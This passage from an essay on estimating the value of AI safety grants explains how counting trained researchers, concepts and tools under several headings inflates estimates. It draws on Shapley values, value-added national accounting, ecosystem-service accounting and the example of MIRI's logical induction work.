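Neither problem arises when someone uses QARYs only to compare one training programme with another, which was their original purpose.

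### How much does a new researcher cost?

The CAIS figures are mostly assumptions about future careers. Arb Research, a consultancy, looked at what people had done after attending AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Arb's directors had attended the camp, although they left the investigation to a colleague.

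Arb studied 101 participants from three online camps and found 21 who had published on AI afterwards but not before, not counting their camp projects. Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a related field. Excluding them left 8 people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers towards AI safety after the camp. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else among the 249 people in question, the rate would be 1.6%.

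Arb settled on a rate of 5–10%. Its two middle estimates of the cost of a new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000, and its extreme estimates were $6,000 and $60,000. Even this range may be too narrow, because Arb had no comparison group and applicants to an AI safety camp may well have been about to enter the field anyway.

One of the assessment's authors then tried to convert the result into QARYs. If a researcher costs $30,000 to recruit and does ten years of research, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1M. Another person in the discussion objected that this was far too optimistic, and the author revised it. At a discount of 20% a year, ten years of research are worth about 4.5 years today. The author also assumed that half of the recruits would become engineers and ignored their work, which left 333 × 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 75 QARYs per $1M. A three-year delay before the research began would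 halve the figure again.

Even the figure of 75 leaves out most of the cost. Using records from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety, Arb estimated that funding a researcher costs about $80,000 a year. Ten years of research would cost $800,000 on top of the $30,000 for recruitment. Before any discounting, that is about 12 research years per $1M instead of 333.

The CAIS table has the same problem. The $500,000 for a research scientist pays for the research itself. The $50,000 for undergraduate stipends pays only for the programme, and somebody else will have to pay the students' salaries when they do research later. The stipends look twice as cost-effective as the scientist (340 against 170), but only the scientist's figure includes the cost of the research labour.

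Arb argued that a funder gets the later research for free if government or industry pays for it. This is true of the funder's own budget but not of the value to the world, because the salary money could have paid for something else. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on measuring the combined effects of several organisations, accounts for such alternatives. In its example, a charity spends $1M on bednets against malaria, which leads a foundation to add $400,000. The charity can count the extra nets among its effects, but it must subtract whatever good the foundation would otherwise have done with the $400,000.

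The same subtraction applies to Lena's salary at the testing body. Suppose the later work of all the researchers in the running example is worth 11 units, and their employers could have achieved 3 units by spending the salaries on something else. The researchers then add 8 units, which is the figure in the estimate. Entering 11 would repeat the mistake in Harberger's Indian irrigation report, which counted the extra crops without the cost of growing them. The studies of CERN's colliders use higher salaries to measure what training is worth. Salaries used this way stand in for the value of the later work, so they cannot be added to it.

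### Alumni of more than one programme

Real careers can involve more programmes than Lena's. One early participant in AI Safety Camp described leaving a job, spending four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course, attending two rounds of the MATS fellowship, and then living on grants as an independent researcher. At least four organisations could list this person among their results.

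Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests that the same researcher is fairly commonly credited to two budgets. Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of alumni from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. Preliminary results suggested that around 80% were still working in AI safety. If every fellowship reported its alumni as researchers it had produced, anyone who attended two of them would be counted twice in the combined total.

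Programmes at different stages of a career are often complements, so each is worth more because the other exists. A camp may interest people in the field, and a fellowship may then make them employable. Suppose someone becomes a researcher only after a camp that costs $30,000 per researcher and a year of further training that costs $53,000 (Arb's average for training grants from the Long-Term Future Fund). The camp reports one researcher for $30,000, and the training provider reports one for $53,000. Adding the reports gives two researchers for $83,000, when there is only one.

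It is also unclear how much of a fellowship's value comes from training. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which made organisations extremely selective. They valued fellowships partly because fellowships let employers watch a candidate work for several months before making an offer. The benefit of helping employers choose between good candidates is the improvement in the choice, which may be worth much less than the whole career of the person they hire. If a shortage of supervisors limits the number of jobs, an extra graduate may take a job that another graduate would have filled.

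The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. This makes long forecasts of a trainee's research, like those in the 2023 models, look less reliable than they did at the time.

Evidence about what alumni would have done otherwise is weak. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports on a survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that respondents' views on what MATS did for them are subjective. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of the programmes' claims, describes MATS as one of the most transparent, but notes that its alumni survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group. MATS had also combined "possibly" and "probably" into a single category of counterfactual impact. Those answers could describe very different probabilities,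 and the same person could answer "possibly" about MATS and "probably" about a camp they had attended earlier.

Apollo Research shows how two programmes can claim the same result. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS quoted Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn: "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." AI Safety Camp's organisers listed two founders of Apollo and four jobs there among their participants' achievements in a funding appeal. Both claims can be right, but a funder who supported both programmes and added Apollo's full value to each would count Apollo twice.

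### Can everyone claim 100%?

Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, warned that organisations throughout effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, were taking credit for the same impact. Suppose a person learns about the movement from one organisation, signs giving pledges with two others, and then donates $1,000 through a fourth. Each organisation spent $500 on reaching people like this donor and counts the full donation, so each reports raising $2 for every $1 it spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

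Savoie thought people's work could also be double counted. The founders of Fortify Health, a nonprofit, could claim all of its impact because it would not exist without them. Charity Science, which had supported them, and the early donors could make the same claim. Savoie recommended that organisations publish their methods, agree on common ones, and submit to independent evaluation.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends the individual claims. A contribution's counterfactual value is the value of the world with it minus the value of the world without it. If three bodies are all necessary for a $1M donation, removing any one loses the whole $1M, so each has a counterfactual value of $1M. Removing all three also loses $1M, so their joint value is $1M, not $3M. These figures are consistent because each compares the actual world with a different imaginary one. It is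 a mistake to assume that the individual values must sum to the joint value.

This reply is logically correct, but Savoie's warning still applies. Someone dividing a budget among the three bodies wants to know what the whole budget achieves, and three accurate reports of $1M each could easily mislead them.

In the discussion of Savoie's post, one commenter illustrated the problem with small numbers. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spends $6 on research. The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to donate, spends $6 on promoting that research. Together they raise $10 for charity, and neither could raise anything without the other. Either the research or the promotion, considered alone, appears to turn $6 into $10, but the two together cost $12.

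The commenter distinguished three situations. If GiveWell will do the research regardless, the donor should pay for the promotion, since $6 produces an extra $10. If GiveWell will do the research only when it expects someone to promote it, paying for the promotion causes a further $6 of spending, and the donor should pay for neither. A donor large enough to fund both should compare the $10 with the full $12 cost.

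Another commenter replied that the second case depends on where GiveWell's $6 would come from. If it came from someone who would otherwise have spent it on nothing useful, the donor's $6 would still lead to $10 going to good charities. If it came from someone who would otherwise have given it to those charities, the net gain would be $10 − $6 = $4, and the donor would do better to give $6 to the charities directly. The same is true of a trainee's later salary, which may or may not come from money that would otherwise have paid for other alignment research.

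Two organisations may rarely both be completely necessary. A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, wrote that it seldom claimed more than 30% of the value of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change eventually, and that its advice had brought the change forward by six months to four years. If Lena would have entered the field two years later without the programme, the programme adds about two years to her research career, not nine.

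Another commenter had asked policy organisations what share of the credit for a change they deserved, but did not know what answers such as "40%" meant. Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better. Fellowships could similarly ask their alumni "When would you have started otherwise?", which can be answered in years.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value divides credit for a joint result by giving each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order in which the contributors could join.

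In the running example, suppose the 8 units depend on both grants. Without the field-building grant there would be nobody ready to hire, and without the agenda nobody would learn to do research. If the agenda grant arrives first, it adds nothing and the field-building grant then adds 8. If they arrive in the opposite order, the agenda grant adds 8. Each grant therefore has a Shapley value of (0 + 8) ÷ 2 = 4 units, although its counterfactual value is 8.

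Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values* argues for using these shares instead of counterfactual values. The shares follow from simple requirements: they must sum to the total, equivalent contributors must receive equal shares, someone who never adds anything must receive nothing, and the value of two separate results together must be the sum of their values.

Shapley values also handle the case in which counterfactual values add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual value of zero, because the other would have invented it anyway. Sempere uses Shapley values to give each of them half the credit. Similarly, if either of two fellowships would have been enough to bring the same person into the field, each has a counterfactual value of zero, and a report that added these values would show no result.

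Sempere's main practical argument is that people who each try to maximise their own counterfactual value can produce less value in total. In an example from a commenter with the username rohinmshah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual value of 15 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so both may prefer the joint project, even though separate projects would produce 20 units in total instead of 15. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to choose the separate projects.

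But suppose Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice can now either complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. She should complete it, but if she still compares her 7.5-unit share with 10, she will fund her own project instead. Defenders of Shapley values answer that Bob's payment is now a fact about the world, and that only people who still have a choice should count as contributors. This seems right, but it makes Alice the only contributor, so her Shapley value is the same as her counterfactual value.

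Sempere also claimed that if everyone maximised their Shapley value per dollar, the group would achieve the most overall. A reader found a counterexample. Two people can produce 100 units on a joint project that is worthless unless both join, but the first person can also produce 60 alone on another project. The first person's Shapley value for the joint project is only 50, so they work alone, and the pair produce 60 units instead of 100.

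The shares also depend on how the estimator counts the contributors. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign, a charity that sends reminders pays $0.40 for each vaccination in its share. If the government becomes ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's cost rises to $2.20, although it has done the same work. In the running example, an estimator might split the agenda grant into one grant for salaries and another for computing. If the 8 units needed all three grants, the field-building grant's share would fall from 4 units to about 2.7.

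Shapley values can give credit to people who did none of the work. Sempere imagines a job worth 100 units with three equally good applicants, all of whom would otherwise be idle. The organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33, including the two who were not hired. These values may fairly describe how competition works, but a training programme should hesitate to report the unsuccessful applicants' shares as research.

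Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, agree that looking only at the last contribution fails when benefits come in lumps. If a rock takes two people to lift, the first worker seems to add nothing, so a farmer who judged by that would never hire anyone. Shapley values solve this problem in principle, but Côté and Steuwer argue that, in aid and development, calculating them takes far more information than anyone has. An estimator needs the value of every possible combination of contributors, which means three values for two grants but 1,023 for ten organisations. Nobody will ever observe most of those combinations.

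An estimator can also discount the same contribution twice. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* considers an election in which the better result is worth $10 billion and ten million people vote for the winner. Sharing that value equally makes each vote worth $1,000. The essay multiplies this by a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, gets a tenth of a cent, and concludes that sharing credit would make voting pointless. Commenters replied that the calculation should use either the share or the probability, not both. A fellowship could make the same mistake by counting only the careers it believes it changed and then dividing the credit for them among everyone who helped.

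### Choosing a figure for each purpose

The two grants probably do not depend on each other completely. Suppose that the agenda grant alone would yield 2 units of later research, because the agenda would train a few people on the job. The field-building grant alone would yield 4, because some of its graduates would find work elsewhere. Together they still yield 8. The counterfactual value of the agenda grant is 8 − 4 = 4 units, and that of the field-building grant is 8 − 2 = 6. These sum to 10, which is 2 more than the grants achieve together. The Shapley values sum to 8:

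| Order of arrival | Agenda grant adds | Field-building grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda grant first | 2 | 6 |
| Field-building grant first | 4 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 5 |

A funder deciding on one more grant should use its counterfactual value. If the funder has already signed the agenda grant, adding the field-building grant yields 6 units of later research for $2M. If the agenda is certain not to go ahead, the field-building grant yields 4. If the agenda is uncertain, the funder can weight the two figures by their probabilities. With a 90% chance that the agenda goes ahead, the field-building grant is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 units. With a 50% chance it is worth 5, which matches its Shapley value only because averaging over the two orders gives both cases equal weight. The funder should also include any effect of the grant on the agenda's chance of success.

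An estimate for a joint budget should count the joint value of 8 units once. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* similarly recommends treating organisations whose decisions depend on each other as a single agent when assigning credit. The estimate in the running example covers both grants, so it doesn't need to divide the credit between the agenda's staff and the training programme. The 8 units enter the failure branch and contribute 0.98 × 8 = 7.84 units to the expected value.

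Shapley values are most useful in reports of past results. If the agenda and the programme publish separate reports that readers are likely to add up, shares of 3 and 5 will give the correct total. The organisations can also accurately report 4 and 6 if each names the other grant and warns readers that the figures can't be added. To calculate the shares, both organisations have to agree on what each would have achieved alone, which would be largely guesswork with the present evidence on alumni. If they can't agree, a single joint report of 8 units is better, because it depends only on comparing the outcome with both grants to the outcome with neither.

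## When is a concept counted both as a result and as a step towards success?

An estimate counts a concept twice when it lists the concept as a result and also includes the full value of the later work that depends on it. This happens easily in research because the main use of a new concept is usually more research, often by the same team.

A concept's value is harder to estimate than a tool's. An estimator can ask a tool's outside users what they would do without it, or find out what a substitute would cost. A concept has no price or download count, and citations can overstate or understate how much people use it. If a team spends two years defining what it means for an AI system to be honest, and three more years building a test from that definition, most of the definition's value may come from its use in the test.

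In the running example, the concept raises the agenda's chance of success from 1% to 2%. Its pathway value is (0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000 = 10 units, which is already included as half of the 20 units in the success branch. The only additional value comes from other people using the concept if the agenda fails, which adds 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 units. The naive estimator adds the 10 units again under a heading such as "conceptual progress". This double count is pathway overlap, as with the tool, and is the largest single part of the 23.32-unit gap between the naive and correct totals.

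The concept still matters a great deal to the agenda. Assume it would be worth 3 units to others whether or not the agenda succeeds. Without it, the expected value of the two grants would be 0.01 × 997 + 0.99 × 13 = 22.84 units, so the concept adds 12.84 units to the correct total of 35.68. As with the tool, the 12.84 units are the figure to compare with the cost of the work, and the total already includes them.

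### The value-added rule

National accountants deal with the same problem whenever one firm's product is used to make another's. Suppose a farmer sells wheat for 10, a miller turns it into flour that sells for 25, and a baker turns the flour into bread that sells for 60.

| Product | Sale price | Cost of input from the previous stage | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Flour | 25 | 10 | 15 |
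| Bread | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 95 | | 60 |

The sales add up to 95, but the economy has produced only 60 worth of bread. An accountant can reach 60 by counting only the bread, or by summing the value added at each stage, which is the value of its output minus the value of its inputs from earlier stages. *What are ecosystem services?* (Boyd and Banzhaf, 2007) gives the example of a car. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, includes the car's value but does not count the steel separately, because the car's price already covers it.

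Mixing the two methods counts some value twice, which is easy to miss because each figure is correct on its own. Someone who counts the bread at 60 and then adds the farmer's value added of 10 gets 70, but the 60 already includes the 10. Adding "conceptual progress" to the expected value of success is the same mistake.

### From a concept to an aligned system

Research stages have no sale prices, but an estimator can ask what a project would be worth on reaching each one. Suppose, ignoring byproducts, that a different agenda also has a 2% chance of producing a success worth 1,000 units. The team has a 20% chance of finding the concept it needs. If it does, it has a 25% chance of turning the concept into a working method, and if that succeeds, a 40% chance of using the method to build an aligned system. The overall chance of success is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 2%.

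| Stage reached | Chance of success from here | Value of the project | Value added since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| Concept found | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| Method works | 40% | 400 | 300 |
| Aligned system built | 100% | 1,000 | 600 |
| Total | | 1,520 | 1,000 |

If everything goes well, the world gains 1,000 units. Adding the project's value at every stage gives 1,520 because it counts some of the same value more than once, just as adding the sales of wheat, flour and bread gives 95.

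The error is harder to see before the research starts, because each entry then includes a probability. An estimator might list a 20% chance of a concept worth 100, a 5% chance of a method worth 400 and a 2% chance of an aligned system worth 1,000. Each entry is worth 20 units, for a total of 60. But the concept is worth 100 only because it might lead to the method, and the method is worth 400 only because it might lead to the system, so the total counts the same 20 units three times.

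The chance of finding the concept adds nothing further to the project's initial value of 20 units. Finding it would raise that value by 80 units, but the team has an 80% chance of not finding it, and the project would then lose the initial 20. The expected gain of 0.20 × 80 = 16 units equals the expected loss of 0.80 × 20 = 16 units.

### Several necessary concepts

Suppose an agenda has no chance of success unless it has all k of the concepts it needs. Each concept then has a counterfactual value of pV, as an indispensable tool does, so these values sum to k × pV. With five necessary concepts and the figures from the running example, the sum is 5 × 20 = 100 units, although success contributes only 20 units to the expected value.

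The size of this error depends partly on how people describe the research. One researcher might call an idea a single theory, while another might divide it into three definitions and a theorem. If all four parts are necessary, the sum rises from 20 units to 80 for the same research.

Concepts can overlap in this way without being strictly necessary. If each of three concepts doubles the chance of success, removing any one lowers that chance from 2% to 1% and loses 10 units, so the three separate losses add up to 30 units. Removing all three lowers the chance to 0.25% and loses 17.5 units, which is the correct figure for the three together.

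The same applies to the tool and the concept in the running example. The tool raises the chance of success from 1.5% to 2%, and the concept raises it from 1% to 2%, so their pathway values are 5 and 10 units. If their effects multiply, the chance without either would be 0.75%, and together they add 12.5 units instead of 15. An estimator who wants a figure for each can add them one at a time. If the concept is added first, it raises the chance from 0.75% to 1.5% and adds 7.5 units, and the tool then adds 5. If the tool is added first, it adds 2.5 units and the concept adds 10. The total is 12.5 units in either order, and the 20 units for success already include it.

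### Means and ends

Decision analysts have a more general rule for what belongs in a sum. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney defines a fundamental objective as something that matters in itself, such as life and health. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve a fundamental one. For example, following safety procedures on a pipeline helps ensure good construction, which reduces accidents and so saves lives and protects the environment. Keeney warns that evaluating a plan on both kinds of objective would be double counting.

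To sort objectives, Keeney suggests asking of each one, "Why do I care about this value?" A funder could ask this about a theory of how an AI system should reason. If the only answer is that the theory would make an aligned system more likely, the theory is a means and its value is already in p. If the theory would also help people who design prediction markets, that is a separate benefit. Funders who also value understanding for its own sake can add a figure for it, as long as that figure leaves out the practical uses.

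The same double counting can go unnoticed in a scoring sheet. Suppose a funder gives each proposal up to ten points for "chance of success" and up to ten for "conceptual progress", then adds the scores. If conceptual progress matters mainly because it leads to success, the funder has given extra weight to agendas whose progress is conceptual.

Keeney recommends going through means objectives one by one to think of better alternatives. A funder can likewise list the concepts a research agenda needs and ask how the team could find them sooner, without adding a separate value for each concept to the total.

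### Final and intermediate services

Economists have argued at length about this problem in valuing nature. A wetland may filter water, support fish and reduce flooding, and some of these services help produce others. Boyd and Banzhaf proposed counting only final services, defined as "components of nature, directly enjoyed, consumed, or used to yield human well-being". The value of these final services already includes the value of the intermediate services that help produce them.

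Boyd and Banzhaf's main example is fishing for pleasure. An angler benefits directly from the lake, the scenery and the fish. The food web that supports the fish is intermediate, and so is the water's chemical quality, because the angler values it for its effect on the fish. But water quality is a final service for a household that drinks from the same lake. Boyd and Banzhaf point out that GDP likewise counts apples sold in shops but not apples that a factory makes into apple sauce.

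A research concept can also be intermediate for one benefit and final for another. The concept in the running example is intermediate when the team uses it to pursue the agenda's goal. Its use by outsiders if the agenda fails needs its own entry, because no other part of the estimate includes it. The estimator therefore has to ask whether each use of the concept, rather than the concept itself, belongs in the total.

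Boyd and Banzhaf allow accountants to measure an intermediate quantity when the final service is too hard to observe. Nobody can count the pollen that reaches each crop, so accountants may have to count nearby bees instead. Similarly, a funder who can't estimate p directly could use conceptual progress as a rough indicator. The indicator has to replace the direct estimate or help to set it, because adding it to the result would count the same thing twice.

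### Does this hide the value of supporting work?

Ecologists have objected that counting only final services makes everything that supports them look worthless. In *Ecosystem services*, Costanza (2008) replied to Wallace, who had proposed strictly separating means from ends. Costanza wrote that such a system would suit "some very different planet from the one we inhabit". Real ecosystems have feedback loops, and the same service can be both intermediate and final. Similarly, the same tyre is a final good if a driver buys it and an intermediate good if a car maker does. Costanza still agreed that adding intermediate and final services together would be double counting in some totals.

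In *Defining and classifying ecosystem services for decision making*, Fisher, Turner and Morling (2009) counted natural processes as services even when people use them only indirectly. They argued that some minimum ecological "infrastructure" has value because the other services couldn't exist without it. They also thought no single classification would suit every decision.

The objection has some force for research. If a budget shows 20 units for success and nothing for the concept, an administrator may conclude that dropping the agenda's conceptual work would lose nothing, when it would actually lose 12.84 units. Boyd and Banzhaf reply that leaving an intermediate product out of the count does not mean it has no value, because its value is included in that of the final product. This is correct, but it prevents the mistake only if the administrator knows it.

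A better remedy is to show the supporting work without adding its value to the total. A draft chapter of the United Nations standard for ecosystem accounting, published by the UN's economic and social affairs department (UN DESA), classifies services as final if people and businesses use them and as intermediate if other ecosystems use them. Both appear in the table, under different headings. An estimate for an agenda could include a note beside the success branch, such as "20 units, of which 10 depend on the concept".

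Potschin-Young, Czúcz and colleagues (2017), in *Intermediate ecosystem services*, would reserve the term "intermediate service" for accounting and otherwise speak of the ecological functions that give rise to services. The same approach would be reasonable for research. People planning an agenda can discuss what a concept does, and they need to ask whether it is intermediate only when someone adds up the benefits.

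Feedback between stages is a more serious difficulty for the value-added method. A failed experiment may lead a team to revise its concept, and the revised concept may lead to a different method. The stages then have no fixed order, so any figure for the value added by "the concept" is partly arbitrary. The agenda's total value is not arbitrary, because it is still the difference in value between the world with the agenda and the world without it.

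### Logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, produced a concept that people have valued in several ways. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses uncertainty about facts that a person could work out with enough time, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

Ordinary probability theory handles this badly because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then in formal logic "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners, including computers, have not had time to find all such implications.

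Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, a reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits from its prices. The researchers found an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that many desirable properties follow. For example, if nobody can predict the distant digits of π efficiently, a logical inductor learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

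The result was an advance in theory, but the algorithm's developers described it as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing resources inefficiently, and its guarantees hold only in the very long run.

Logical induction is one output, however many publications describe it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presents the logical induction condition again, and the original paper also has an abridged version. A funder who valued MIRI's output per paper would have counted the idea more than once before considering any of its uses. Economists who value scientific papers, as in the studies of CERN's colliders, face a similar problem.

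The concept's value as an input depends on what later research can do with it. MIRI wanted a better theory of how AI systems should reason, so any help that logical induction gave to that agenda belongs in MIRI's p. Its use elsewhere is a byproduct. One possible example is *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which sets out the framework in detail and calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. This is good evidence that the idea was taken up beyond the original paper, but it doesn't show how much harder the later research would have been without it, or what that research was worth.

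### What a good result reveals about a team

Logical induction had a third role, as evidence of what MIRI's researchers could do. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains why the grant-maker recommended giving MIRI $3.75M over three years, after giving it $500,000 in 2016. One main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Most of the advice Open Philanthropy had received still left it sceptical about the value of MIRI's research, but the review strengthened the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

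This reasoning uses the review to revise an opinion about MIRI's research as a whole, which in this estimate mostly means changing p. It does not add logical induction to a list of benefits.

Suppose a funder thinks a team is equally likely to be strong, with a 3.5% chance of success, or weak, with a 0.5% chance. The average chance is 2%, so if success is worth 1,000 units, its expected value is 20 units. A strong team would receive a very positive review 80% of the time and a weak team only 20% of the time. After such a review, the funder should think the team has an 80% chance of being strong. The chance of success becomes 0.8 × 3.5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 2.9%, and the expected value rises to 29 units. The review has already added 9 units, so adding another 9 for "demonstrated ability" would count it twice.

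If the review is poor, the same calculation gives 1.1%, or 11 units. The two results are equally likely in advance, and their average is the original 20. A review therefore doesn't make an agenda more valuable on average, although it can help a funder choose. Suppose the money could produce 15 units elsewhere. Without a review, the funder would back the agenda and expect 20 units. With one, the funder could back the agenda after a good review and switch after a poor one, for an average of (29 + 15) ÷ 2 = 22 units. The extra 2 units are a benefit of commissioning the review before deciding, not an extra benefit of the concept.

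Evidence of a team's ability can also distort an expert's estimate of how much a concept contributed. Suppose an expert gives an agenda a 2% chance of success, and says it would have been 0.5% if the team had never found its concept. The concept then seems to be worth 15 units. But part of the drop may reflect a lower opinion of the team, which would have been just as able if it had happened to miss the idea. If the same team without the concept would have had a 1% chance, the concept contributed 10 units, and the other 5 reflect what it revealed about the team's ability. The estimator should ask the expert about "the same people, without this idea".

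A funder can also count the same evidence twice. According to Open Philanthropy's 2016 write-up, two reviewers judged logical induction from a presentation before MIRI published it. If the funder had raised p after the presentation, it should have raised p again only for what was new in the later paper and review. The favourable opinion was new evidence because it came from a kind of outside expert that Open Philanthropy had previously been unable to find.

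The larger grant is a poor measure of how far the estimate moved. Open Philanthropy had made other grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) says the $1.25M a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. A later grant gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, even though Open Philanthropy saw the basic arguments for and against much as before.

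### The value of partial ideas

Some alignment researchers think estimates like these give too little credit to ideas that are incomplete or partly wrong. They argue that science rarely advances through a single correct insight. Copernicus's model of the planets at first predicted their positions no better than the older model did, and computer science grew partly out of a dispute over the foundations of mathematics. Valuing either one only by its chance of solving the original problem would have missed most of what it led to. On this view, a funder can doubt every current alignment proposal and still have good reason to support many of them, because each may contribute a piece of the eventual solution.

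A concept's potential to help many other teams is a good reason to take the failure branch seriously. In the running example, the concept is worth 3 units to others if the agenda fails, which is equivalent to raising one other team's chance of a 1,000-unit success by 0.3 percentage points. If it did the same for ten teams whose successes would each be worth a separate 1,000 units, it would be worth 30 units, and the failure branch would gain 0.98 × 27 = 26.46 units. The concept would then contribute more through other people's work than the agenda's own chance of success does. If the ten teams were all trying to solve the same problem, the gain would be slightly smaller, because the world needs only one solution.

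The historical examples are weaker evidence for any particular concept because they don't show how often unpromising ideas succeed. People remember the ones that turned out well and forget most of the others. Alignment research also has a specific problem to solve, perhaps by a deadline, and an idea that eventually proves useful elsewhere may not help. Justifying a figure of 30 units would require some account of which teams might use the concept and what they would do without it.

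The total should count each use of an idea only once, even if the idea is very fruitful. Suppose the funder also supports one of the other teams, and an expert has given that team a 1.3% chance of success, assuming it will have the concept. The second team's estimate then already includes the 0.3 points. If the funder adds the two estimates, it must subtract the 3 units from one of them.

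## How large are the errors, and when do they change a decision?

The naive estimate of 59 units contains four errors of very different sizes, which together add 23.32 units to the correct total of 35.68.

| Error | Calculation | Units | Share of the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch overlap, all byproducts | 0.02 × 16 | 0.32 | 1.4% |
| Pathway overlap, tool | 0.005 × 1,000 | 5 | 21.4% |
| Pathway overlap, concept | 0.01 × 1,000 | 10 | 42.9% |
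| Researchers credited to both grants | 8 counted once too often | 8 | 34.3% |
| Total | | 23.32 | 100% |

Branch overlap may be the easiest error to spot, because the naive formula lacks the factor 1 − p, but correcting it alone would lower the estimate only from 59 units to 58.68. The two pathway entries add 15 units to a success branch worth 20.

### How the errors depend on the chance of success

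Let f be the share of the agenda's chance of success that depends on a byproduct, so that f = (p − p₀) ÷ p. In the running example, f is a quarter for the tool and a half for the concept. Let T be the value of the researchers' later work, and n the number of times the estimate includes it. The errors are then:

- branch overlap: pB
- pathway overlap, for each byproduct: f × pV
- repeated credit: (n − 1) × T

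Byproducts should contribute (1 − p)B to the total, but an estimate with branch overlap includes the full B. This overstates their contribution by p ÷ (1 − p), which is about 2% when p is 2% and 100% when p is 50%.

The next table varies p and adjusts V to keep pV at 20 units. The values of the byproducts stay the same, and the tool still accounts for a quarter of the chance of success and the concept for half.

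| p | V | Branch overlap | Pathway overlap | Repeated credit | Correct total | Naive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.32 | 15 | 8 | 35.68 | 59 |
| 10% | 200 | 1.6 | 15 | 8 | 34.4 | 59 |
| 50% | 40 | 8 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 59 |
| 90% | 22.2 | 14.4 | 15 | 8 | 21.6 | 59 |

The naive total stays at 59 because it includes the byproducts at full value whatever the chance of failure. The correct total falls as failure becomes less likely. At a 50% chance of failure, branch overlap is as large as the repeated credit for researchers, and the naive total is more than twice the correct one.

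Someone checking the estimate for a long shot should therefore look first for pathway overlap, and then for people or tools that appear under two headings. For a likely success, branch overlap is also worth checking early. A likely success may also depend less on any one tool. If a team has a 90% chance of success with a tool and an 80% chance without it, f is only one ninth.

Branch overlap as a fraction of the success branch is B ÷ V, so a high p alone does not make the overlap important. If V stayed at 1,000 while p rose to 50%, branch overlap would still be 8 units, but the success branch would be worth 500 and the pathway overlap would be 375. Branch overlap matters most when success is likely and worth little more than the byproducts, as it might be for a routine software project.

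### A reversed ranking

Suppose the funder could spend the same $12M on a rival plan that has a 5% chance of producing 900 units and no byproducts. The rival's expected value is 45 units. The naive estimate for the agenda is 59 units, so a funder who trusted it would choose the agenda. The correct estimate for the agenda is 9.32 units lower than the rival's, so that choice would lose about a fifth of the expected value the money could have produced.

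Correcting only one of the four errors would not reverse the choice. Without the concept's 10 extra units, the naive total would still be 49, and without the researchers' 8 it would be 51. Removing both gives 41, which puts the rival ahead. But a single error can cause the wrong choice, since adding only the concept's pathway value to the correct total gives 45.68 units, just above the rival.

The errors change this decision only if the rival is worth between 35.68 and 59 units. Outside that range, correcting them leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking could also stay correct if the estimator inflated both plans by the same 65%, because the rival would then appear to be worth about 74 units and would still win. But double counting tends to favour plans with long lists of byproducts, and the rival here has none. Even equal inflation could lead a funder who accepts any plan above a fixed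 standard to accept one that is below it.

### Leaving out a cost

The comparison gets worse if the estimator includes the benefits of field-building but leaves out its $2M cost, perhaps because the money comes from another budget.

| Benefits | Cost included | Units per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 35.68 | $12M | 2.97 |
| Correct, 35.68 | $10M | 3.57 |
| Naive, 59 | $12M | 4.92 |
| Naive, 59 | $10M | 5.90 |

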